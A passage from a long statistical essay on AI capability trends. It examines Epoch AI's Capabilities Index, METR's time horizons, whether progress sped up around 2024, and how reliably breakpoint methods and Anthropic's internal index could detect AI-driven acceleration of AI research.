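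These positions depend on very little data, since most groups have only two to four scores. The top performer combines the best GeoBench player with a mathematician who won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The mathematician's score covers all of MATH, but the lab entered it as a score on the hardest level only. The committee's 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that at least one of several teams solved in four and a half hours with internet access. The human results also come from studies with different time limits, tools and rewards.

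The lab expects models to reach the top performer's level by October 2027, though it advises taking the date "with a grain of salt". Its refit puts GPT-5 at 2.81, so the frontier would have to gain about 0.8 units a year from that model's release to meet the date. That is faster than the 0.69 units a year that Ho and colleagues found for the period after April 2024.

A reader objected to the labels, arguing that average people, skilled generalists and experts all still have jobs, so in some sense AI can't have overtaken them. The reader thought the labels obscured a narrower finding, already obvious from METR's work, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks.

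The lab replied that real experts who took these tests with limited time did worse than the leading models. It agreed that this doesn't mean models can replace experts, because actual work involves ambiguity, judgement and long projects that benchmarks leave out. The experts' results support the measurements, but they don't justify using "domain expert" as a unit of progress, because half a step towards expert level on exam questions could correspond to much less than half a step towards doing an expert's job.

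### Months

Dividing the gap between two models' scores by the yearly rate of improvement gives the gap in years. Ho and colleagues do this to compare developers. The ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI's work on open-weight models gives gaps in both points and months, so it can be used to check the rate of 15 points a year. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. But at 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take 6.4 months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate has the same mismatch, with a gap of 7 points, or 5.6 months at that rate, but a reported lag of three months.

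The difference arises partly because the frontier rises in steps. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* measures the lag directly, by finding the first closed model that reached the open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The best closed model that day was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, and dividing that gap by the frontier's rate of gain also gives about five months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The same division then gives more than six months, although the directly measured lag had grown by only three days.

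Steps alone don't seem to explain Epoch's average of four months. Looking back in the same table gives lags of at least five and a half months for Kimi K2.5 and eight for Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Epoch may use a more lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. It also says the 8-point gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

A small error in an open model's score can change its estimated lag behind closed models by months. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, just below GPT-5's 150 from August 2025. If GLM-5.1 had scored one point higher, the first closed model to match it would have been Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have fallen from eight months to under five. Epoch's interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so its score could easily be off by a point.

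*How far behind are open models?* raises two further difficulties. Record scores depend partly on luck, so the comparison favours closed models if researchers test more of them. It is also unclear which date to assign to a lag. DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, which could be the gap when o1-preview came out or when R1 caught up.

The lag also varies by subject and by group of models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the general index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. So eight points is perhaps four to eight months, and a more precise figure would need a stated method.

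### Computing power and better algorithms

Developers improve models partly by using more computing power, or compute, to train them, and partly by using it better. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability, and F is the number of arithmetic operations in its final training run. The number k sets how much capability extra compute adds. The number b is higher for models that get more out of the same compute, so the researchers treat it as a measure of algorithmic quality.

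The first estimate of k used Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 model families. Each family has four models of different sizes trained with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within a family should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. By this estimate, doubling compute adds 0.12 units, or about 2.8 ECI points, and gaining 15 points from compute alone would take about 43 times as much compute.

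With k fixed, the researchers could calculate b for other models whose training compute they knew or could estimate. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Someone who trained a model with the same compute a year later would therefore expect it to be 0.297 units more capable, or about 7 ECI points. Alternatively, they could keep the capability the same and use less compute. To cancel a rise of 0.297 in b, the term k × ln(F) has to fall by 0.297, so F falls by a factor of:

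exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This is the sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Better algorithms would then account for a little over half of the total gain of 0.55 units a year, and compute growing about 4.5-fold a year would account for the rest. The split is only approximate because the calculation of b excluded distilled models (models trained to imitate larger ones) and models without a compute estimate, while the total includes both.

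The range around the sixfold figure is very wide, from 1 to 50 times, mainly because the three families give different values of k:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly gain at constant compute | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 units | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 units | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 units | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

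A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute brings less capability, better algorithms must account for more of the observed progress, which raises the yearly gain in b. The formula then divides that larger gain by a smaller k. It also takes the exponential of the quotient, so moderate differences between the families lead to estimates of 4 and 20 times.

The researchers don't know why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low k. They are more suspicious of its result, but saw no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the central estimate would be four or five times.

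Other methods give estimates too far apart to settle the matter. When the researchers estimated k from all models with known compute instead of from families, they got 0.22 and a yearly fall of only 2.7-fold. That k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gave a yearly fall of 20-fold.

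They also looked directly for later models that matched an earlier capability with less compute. The compute needed fell by 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. Such comparisons can be badly wrong over short periods. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound over a year to 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

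Calling b "better algorithms" also gives algorithms too much credit, because b includes everything that the final training run's compute doesn't explain. Better data raises b, and so does compute spent elsewhere, such as on generating training text with another model or letting a reasoning model think longer before it answers. Some of the 7 points a year at "constant" compute may therefore come from compute that F doesn't include.

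The equation also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If a new method helps large training runs more than small ones, it raises k as well as b, and the saving at the frontier could be larger than the estimate from the LLaMA families. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

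## Testing whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch has tested whether progress sped up three times: in the paper of late 2025, in a short analysis of data up to December 2025, and in a longer report of April 2026. Each time, it found that the frontier has risen faster since some point in 2024. The size of the speed-up is less certain because it depends on how slow progress was before, and there are few good scores from those years.

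### Two lines with a bend

The first two analyses fitted the record scores with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

before the breakpoint: score = v + s₁ × (t − T)

after the breakpoint: score = v + s₂ × (t − T)

Here t is a model's release date, T is the date of the breakpoint, v is the ECI score where the two lines meet, and s₁ and s₂ are the yearly gains before and after T. A computer tries many values of T, finds the best-fitting lines for each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. The speed-up is s₂ divided by s₁, a ratio that doesn't depend on the choice of anchors.

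Ho and colleagues used models from 2023 onwards and found a breakpoint in April 2024. The frontier's annual gain rose from 0.352 capability units (about 8.4 ECI points) before the breakpoint to 0.689 (about 16.4 points) after it. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that they used to declare an acceleration. The narrow miss matters little, because the threshold is a convention and the same procedure often detected false accelerations in simulated data. When they added around 100 scores, mostly from older models, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024. The average pace over the whole period also fell, from 0.55 units a year to 0.42.

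For the second analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, but no further, because it had only two usable models from 2019 and 2020. It included models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores, although every record-setting model had at least four. Adding the old models hardly changed the ranking of the others. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th place to 102nd.

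The data covered 149 models, of which 17 set records. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and 8 April 2024 fit the data best. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch's summary reports this as a 90% acceleration. The first version of this analysis fitted the two lines in a way that made the second line's fit slightly worse than it could have been. Correcting this changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year and the breakpoint by one day.

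The two analyses agree closely, but they share a method and much of their data, so the second is only partly an independent confirmation of the first.

### How strong the evidence for a breakpoint is

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can bend. The useful question is whether they fit better by more than the extra flexibility would explain. Epoch AI judged this by AIC and BIC, which add a penalty to the errors for each estimated value. Lower values are better:

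AIC = n × ln(S / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(S / n) + k × ln(n)

S is the sum of the squared errors, n is the number of records and k is the number of estimated values. With 17 records, each estimated value adds a penalty of 2 to AIC and about 2.8 to BIC.

| | One line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated values (k) | 2 | 4 |
| Total squared error (S) | 237 | 138 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

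The squared errors in this table come from refitting the lines to Epoch's published scores, which reproduces its AIC and BIC values. The two-line fit does better on both measures. Epoch converts the differences into odds in its favor of 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC.

Those odds favour the two lines too strongly, because both measures treat the breakpoint as one ordinary estimated value. Epoch tried 5,000 dates and kept the one that fit best. Neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so the search had fewer than 5,000 independent chances to find a good one, but still more than one. Even if the frontier had risen in a straight line, random variation in 17 scores would usually make a bend at some date appear to improve the fit. If the breakpoint were penalised as three estimated values instead of one, the two lines would still score better than the single line on AIC (47.6 against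 48.8, where lower is better) but worse on BIC (52.7 against 50.4).

Epoch also bootstrapped the records, repeating the comparison on 2,000 resamples. The two lines did better on AIC in 90% of resamples and on BIC in about 80%. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two records. The bootstrap can't correct for the search for the best date, because every resample repeats that search. A typical resample of 17 records also contains only about 11 different ones, and the repeats count as if they were new evidence.

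Bootstrapping the full list of models gave these ranges:

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Gain after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

So the new rate of progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and the change could have come at any point in the 17 months starting three days after GPT-4's release. "April 2024" is the middle of this wide range, so it doesn't show that something happened on that date.

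Choosing the date for a reason other than the fit avoids the search. The obvious candidate is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. With the breakpoint fixed there, the rate of improvement across the same 17 records is 9.1 points a year before and 16.8 after, again a ratio of about 1.85. The squared error rises from 138 to 159, but there is one fewer value to estimate, so AIC is 44.0 and BIC is 46.5. Both are close to the values for April and better than those for the single line. The choice still involves some hindsight, because people identified reasoning models as a turning point after seeing how well they did.

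The misdated Gemini 1.5 Pro in this edition also has a small effect. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the record-setting models moves the best breakpoint to about mid-May 2024 and raises the ratio to about 2.

### The slow year after GPT-4

In Epoch's data, the record score rose from 104.0 to 125.8 in the 15 months ending with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. It then rose by only about a point and a half in almost 13 months, reaching 127.3 with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The line fitted before the breakpoint averages these two periods into a pace of 8.3 points a year, which describes neither of them well. Three of the early models, Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, account for three quarters of the total squared error in the two-line fit.

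Only four records date from before 2023: DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA, and GPT-3.5. Their scores are very uncertain. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG runs from 93.9 to 127.2, so its upper end is above GPT-4's score. Epoch AI advises caution with all estimates from before 2023.

Gopher is also on the list partly by default. The first model in any series sets a record, because there is nothing earlier for it to beat. To see how much the starting point matters, we can refit the two lines to the same published scores, keep the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, and change only the first record:

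| First record | Release | Gain before | Gain after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (Epoch's choice) | December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

The pace before the breakpoint varies fourfold, while the pace after it hardly changes. The ratio of the later pace to the earlier one therefore also varies fourfold, from a modest speed-up to a sixfold one.

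Epoch AI says that its conclusions "do not change substantially" if it excludes the models from before 2023. The direction does hold, since progress is faster after the breakpoint in every row. But the ratio may have stayed near 2 only because of another model that counts as a record by default. If the series starts in January 2023, its first record is LLaMA-65B, which scored 109.0, nearly ten points less than GPT-3.5 had a year earlier. Starting from this lower score makes the early line steeper, which reduces the ratio.

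The paper's main analysis probably has the same weakness. On its scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-4o, released 14 months later in May 2024, is at 1.77. That is a gain of about 0.15 units a year, far below the early pace of 0.352, so the early pace must depend partly on a weaker model released before GPT-4.

The standstill may have more to do with GPT-4's long lead than with the pace of the field, since rivals could improve for a year without breaking the record. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.2 in July 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 the following February, a gain of 11.6 points a year during the supposed slow period. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic's models gained 13.4 points a year, which is faster but far from double. The comparison depends heavily on Claude 2, whose interval runs from 106 to 125.5, so it can't show that Anthropic's pace was steady,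 only that quick progress is compatible with a flat record.

The scores therefore support the claim that the record rose very slowly in the year after GPT-4 and has risen by about 15 points a year since spring 2024, but not the broader claim that progress doubled. It is much harder to say whether 15 points a year is fast compared with 2021 and 2022.

### Eight curves and four measures

The second analysis compared only a straight line and a line with one bend. Epoch AI noted that it had not tried smooth exponential growth, in which the yearly gain rises continuously instead of jumping at a particular date. That gradual acceleration would also make the bent line fit better than the straight one.

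The report of April 2026 filled this gap. Epoch AI compared eight curves, where y is the score, t is time and the other letters are values to estimate:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with at most one bend | One or two joined lines, chosen by BIC | A change of pace on one date, or none |
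| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b exp(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite on a fixed date |

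Epoch tested which curve best predicts data it wasn't fitted to. For the index, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and checked the predictions against later models. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, Epoch chose the average error over the following six months as its main criterion. Testing predictions is a fairer way to compare the curves than AIC, because a curve that bends to match random variation will usually predict badly.

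Epoch ran the test on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two new indices that it built from results on individual questions. One new index combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other uses only WeirdML V2.

On the first three measures, the reasoning split did best. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. To decide which curves were close to the best, Epoch left out single results or short stretches of data and checked whether the order changed. It calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

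The smooth curves predict from dates alone. The reasoning split has an advantage over them because it uses a label, "reasoning model", that people created for a group of models that had turned out to be unusually good.

The scores since September 2024 give some evidence against smooth acceleration. In the September 2026 edition, Epoch AI describes reasoning models' progress as linear. The frontier gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If progress had kept accelerating, the second rate would have been higher, although with so few models a small difference could easily go undetected.

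WeirdML V2 was the only measure that showed no sign of a speed-up. A single straight line predicted its results best, but Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon series is the best outside check because it doesn't depend on linking old benchmarks to new ones. If Epoch's scale were stretched at the top, the index would show a false acceleration that would not appear in METR's series.

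Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 when it looked for a breakpoint in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Ho and colleagues cite METR's early finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a 75% acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay on METR's update of early 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, which makes growth twice as fast as before. It also notes that the index's pace roughly doubled in early 2024.

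These figures differ partly because they compare different periods. Comparing the trend since 2024 with a single trend since 2019, which includes some of the fast years, differs from comparing the periods before and after a breakpoint. All the figures show faster progress, and the range from 1.4 to 2 lies within Epoch's interval for the index.

METR's results also show a slow period after GPT-4. In Epoch's copy of the data, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo reached 8.6 minutes, but the April 2024 version reached 6.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 18.7 minutes in June 2024.

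The agreement makes it less likely that the speedup is an artifact of the index's scale, but it is weaker evidence that AI in general improved faster. Both series mostly cover the same models from the same few companies, and METR's tasks are largely software work, which also makes up a large share of the index. Both series would have sped up even if developers had concentrated on programming in 2024 and neglected everything else.

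### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

The most common explanation for the change is the arrival of reasoning models. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI says several related changes came within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and more computation for each answer. The scores alone don't show how much each one contributed.

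Reasoning models raised the record. In the September 2026 edition, o1-mini scored 136.6, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best earlier model. Reasoning models have set every record since then.

But o1-preview and o1-mini came out five months after the best-fitting breakpoint, and after the end of its 90% interval. This objection isn't decisive, because the fit doesn't locate the breakpoint precisely, as the calculation with a September breakpoint showed. Models that don't reason at length provide better evidence, because their scores also began to rise faster. Among the ten non-reasoning models that Epoch AI lists as setting a record for that group, the best score rose from 126.2 to 127.6 between March 2023 and April 2024, and then to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a rate of 11 points a year for the later rise.

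This also weakens Epoch AI's comparison of 14 points a year for reasoning models with 6 for non-reasoning models. The lower figure depends almost entirely on GPT-4. A line through all ten non-reasoning records rises by 6.4 points a year, but a line through the nine after GPT-4 rises by 10.8. Compared with the 10.8 figure, reasoning models improved about 1.3 times as fast, rather than more than twice as fast.

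METR's measurements support the same conclusion. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had a horizon of 29.6 minutes, longer than the 22.2 minutes of o1-preview. So something other than reasoning was already improving models during 2024. Better training data and earlier forms of reinforcement learning are plausible explanations, but developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell.

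Help from AI systems in AI research is a much less likely cause. In April 2024 the best models had time horizons of less than ten minutes, so they could have done very little of a researcher's work.

### More computation for each answer

The index doesn't account for the cost of an answer, so part of the speed-up could come from spending more on each one. *METR Time Horizons* mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that higher spending has been the main cause of recent gains, and says that if he is right, progress will soon return to its pre-2024 pace.

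Gains from spending more on each answer are real in the sense that the model does solve harder problems. They differ from gains in training because users have to pay for them again with each question, and nobody can multiply that spending indefinitely. Separating the two would require scores for old and new models at the same cost per answer, which the index doesn't provide.

### A jump, a long ramp or a lasting change

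o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. At the old pace of 8.3 points a year, the record would have reached about 155 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. This rules out the simplest version of the single-jump explanation, in which reasoning models raised the frontier quickly for a few months and progress then returned to its old pace.

A slower version is harder to exclude. *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers have been scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low base, and that the pace will fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of their computing power. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of computing power on ordinary training and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100. If each tenfold increase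 improves the model by the same amount, the early improvements need little extra computing power, but the later ones soon need more than the developer can supply.

On this view, the years since 2024 are a long period of faster progress between two slower ones, and a straight line fitted to those years can't show when that period will end. The argument is plausible, but the index showed no slowdown up to the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

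Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turn a similar idea into a formula for METR's time horizon:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without long reasoning, and "reasoning" is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that lack it. Each follows a separate S-curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Because the parts multiply, the total can look like steady exponential growth if a new technology starts to drive progress as an old one levels off. That growth continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive.

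They fitted this to METR's 15 leading models. The base part passed its steepest point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to reach its own in June 2026. Two S-curves matched the horizons far better than two exponential curves did, with a mean squared error of 204 against 2,875. The authors don't claim the forecast is rigorous. With 15 models and this many values to estimate, a close fit proves little, and errors measured in minutes depend mostly on the few models with the longest horizons.

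They also fitted a single S-curve, which passed its steepest point in June 2025. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, and the best horizons in June 2025 were around an hour and a half, so this version implies a ceiling of a few hours. METR has since measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That result counts against the single curve but not against the idea of successive technologies, because the two-part version allows growth to continue for longer.

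The success rate also matters. METR's headline horizon uses 50%, but METR also publishes one for 80%. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* reads the 80% series as stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise up to o3, and then a return to the earlier slope, which would be a jump with no lasting change of pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise finds Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% but on or a little below it at 80%. The index agrees better with the 50% series. It has no equivalent of the 80% threshold, so it can't show whether models' reliability has improved as quickly as their capability.

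### Gains in only some kinds of work

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. The three measures that show a speed-up, including the index, concentrate on these two fields, so Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Scores on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, even though its programming tasks are marked automatically, which suggests that easy checking is not enough to explain the faster progress elsewhere. Epoch suggests that WeirdML V2 differs because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If so, the speed-up may apply mainly to the kinds of work that developers train models on most, rather than to all checkable subjects.

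Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes a related but more sceptical argument that capabilities in the areas we measure "aren't accelerating, they're continuing", while AI systems spread into new areas one by one as researchers turn to them. It adds that laboratories commonly buy new training data that looks practically identical to the tests, which makes rising scores less impressive. The numbers fit poorly with the claim that capabilities aren't accelerating, at least for the period since GPT-4. Buying test-like data could explain part of the rise if this practice has grown since 2024, and Ho and colleagues' comparison of advertised and unadvertised benchmarks was too imprecise to rule that out.

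Changes in the benchmarks could also create a bend. The breakpoint comes when the record is just above 127, by which point many older tests had stopped separating the best models. Above that, the scores depend increasingly on newer and harder tests, with more mathematics, programming and computer use. If the fit places those tests too far apart, the frontier will seem to speed up as it reaches them. METR's series makes it unlikely that this effect explains the whole change, but the effect could explain some of the difference between METR's 40% and the index's 85%.

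The clearest check would use a fixed set of benchmarks that were neither too hard for the models of 2022 nor too easy for those of 2026. Epoch says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks with such a wide range.

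## Watching for a further speed-up

If AI systems take over more of AI research, each model could help its developer build the next one sooner, and that one would help still more. Progress would then speed up even if nobody added researchers or computing power. This should make the line through the record scores on the index steeper.

### Simulated accelerations

To test how well this works, Ho and colleagues simulated data with a known speed-up. The true capabilities of the simulated models rose by about 0.55 units a year until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast. The benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. A typical run had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. The researchers tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped any score below 5% or above 95%.

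They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone and searched the records for a breakpoint, as they did with the real data. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time the most. On average, detection took 4.1 times as long with four times the baseline noise as with half the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

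The size of the acceleration hardly affected how soon the method detected it, which surprised the researchers. It detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. One possible reason is that the benchmarks didn't speed up along with the models. After an eightfold acceleration, models would soon score above 95% on many tests, and the simulation discards those scores. Epoch's rule requiring four mid-range results could have a similar effect on real models, delaying the index's response most when progress is fastest.

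The simulation also leaves out other difficulties of real data. Its models have no special strengths, and nobody reports results selectively. The formula for true capabilities printed in the paper also adds random variation only before the acceleration, which would make the later slope unusually easy to measure. This may be an error in the text rather than the code.

The real frontier is probably noisier as well. In the paper's example, models typically differ from the trend by 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points. Epoch's 90% range for the next frontier model in November 2026 was almost ten points wide, which implies a typical error of about three points. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the record would rise above the old trend line by about 1.2 points a month. The top of Epoch's range was about six points above the line, so the record would take about five months to exceed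 the range. At the average rate since September 2024, only about three models would set records in that time.

Those months count from the first public release of a faster-improving model, so the acceleration inside a laboratory would have begun earlier still.

### What a positive signal is worth

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on invented data with no acceleration. It falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They say the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation, but not for proving them.

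How much an alarm should change anyone's mind depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose we watch 1,000 periods, and the pace really doubles in 50 of them. The paper gives no overall detection rate, so assume the method catches 90% of real accelerations. It would then raise 45 correct alarms and 361 false ones (38% of the other 950), so only 11% of alarms would be real. In general:

chance that an alarm is real = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

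Here p is the share of periods with a real acceleration, h is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With h at 90%, the formula gives:

| Share of periods with a real acceleration | Alarm is real, if 14% false alarms | If 38% | If 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 11% | 8% |
| 20% | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

Even if a method never missed an acceleration, its alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38). Someone who thinks an acceleration is as likely as not can learn something from such an alarm, but anyone who thinks it very unlikely should remain doubtful.

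Finding no acceleration would be more informative. If the method detects 90% of accelerations and finds none, a 20% estimated chance of an acceleration should fall to about 4%. If it detects only 60%, the estimate falls only to about 14%, so the missing detection rate matters a good deal.

Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Three independent checks, each with a 38% chance of a false alarm, would give a 76% chance of at least one. Ho and colleagues describe their rule as ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for checking data repeatedly. Such methods set a stricter threshold to keep the risk of a false alarm low over the whole series of checks, but they take longer to detect a real speed-up.

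### Anthropic's internal index

Developers are best placed to notice an acceleration early because they can score models before release. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks), AECI applies Epoch's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

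The anchors may differ too. Todd reports being told that Anthropic mistakenly set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, instead of the June original. Epoch AI gives the October version 134.3. If GPT-5 is at 150 on both scales, 20 points on Anthropic's scale would equal 15.7 on Epoch's, and an Anthropic score of 161 would be about 158.6 on Epoch's. Ratios between two slopes on the same scale would not change.

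Anthropic tracks such a ratio. It picks a date, fits one line to its best models before that date and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. Under its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a doubling of the overall pace counts as a "dramatic acceleration" if it lasts.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. With Mythos Preview included, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, when the break was placed at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). When the break was placed at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four.

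The second figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. The two releases were only 61 days apart, so a two-point error in that score would change a slope drawn between them by 12 points a year. With the earlier break, the same error would still change the slope by about five points a year.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later. Its system card fitted a line rising 13.6 points a year to Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the normal scatter, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. On that trend, reaching Mythos Preview's score would have taken another five months.

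Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't advance the frontier and does not count toward the slope ratio. It looks like evidence against an acceleration, but it is a weak test of whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research, because work on Opus 4.7 must have been well under way before anyone could use Mythos Preview to help.

### A single jump or a faster trend

A slope ratio can't distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace until some time has passed. Suppose a developer's models gain 15 points a year, plus a one-time jump of six points. Over the year that includes the jump, they gain 21 points, or 1.4 times the old pace. Over two years, they average 18 points a year, or 1.2 times the old pace. If the pace had doubled and stayed there, the ratio would be near two over either period.

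Anthropic's ratio has not faded in this way. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In November, METR put the figure at 1.9 after adding unreleased Anthropic models.

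thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training the three recent ones, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026.

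This is decent evidence for a faster trend at Anthropic. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see how far each model lies from the line, because three models trained within a few months of each other may share the same recent improvement.

### One company and the whole field

On Epoch's public index, the frontier stayed close to its earlier trend through September 2026, and this contrast became the centre of a dispute.

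The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to plot Mythos Preview beside models from OpenAI and Google. He put Mythos Preview at about 161, which Todd cites as an outside estimate that the model was on trend. Epoch's later trend line is consistent with this, passing through about 160 on the day of the announcement. But a commenter on Todd's post pointed out that the chart isn't an independent measurement, because it uses Anthropic's own data.

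The commenter's point also implies that if the conversion only shifts and stretches the scale, it can't remove a bend from the Claude models' scores. Instead, the comparison changed. Mythos Preview was far above the line through earlier Claude models, but close to a line through the best models from any company.

Epoch's public scores for Claude models show how this can happen:

| Models | Period | Points a year |
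|---|---|---|
| Whole frontier, o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 14.8 |
| Whole frontier, GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 14.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2024 to November 2025 | 13.4 |
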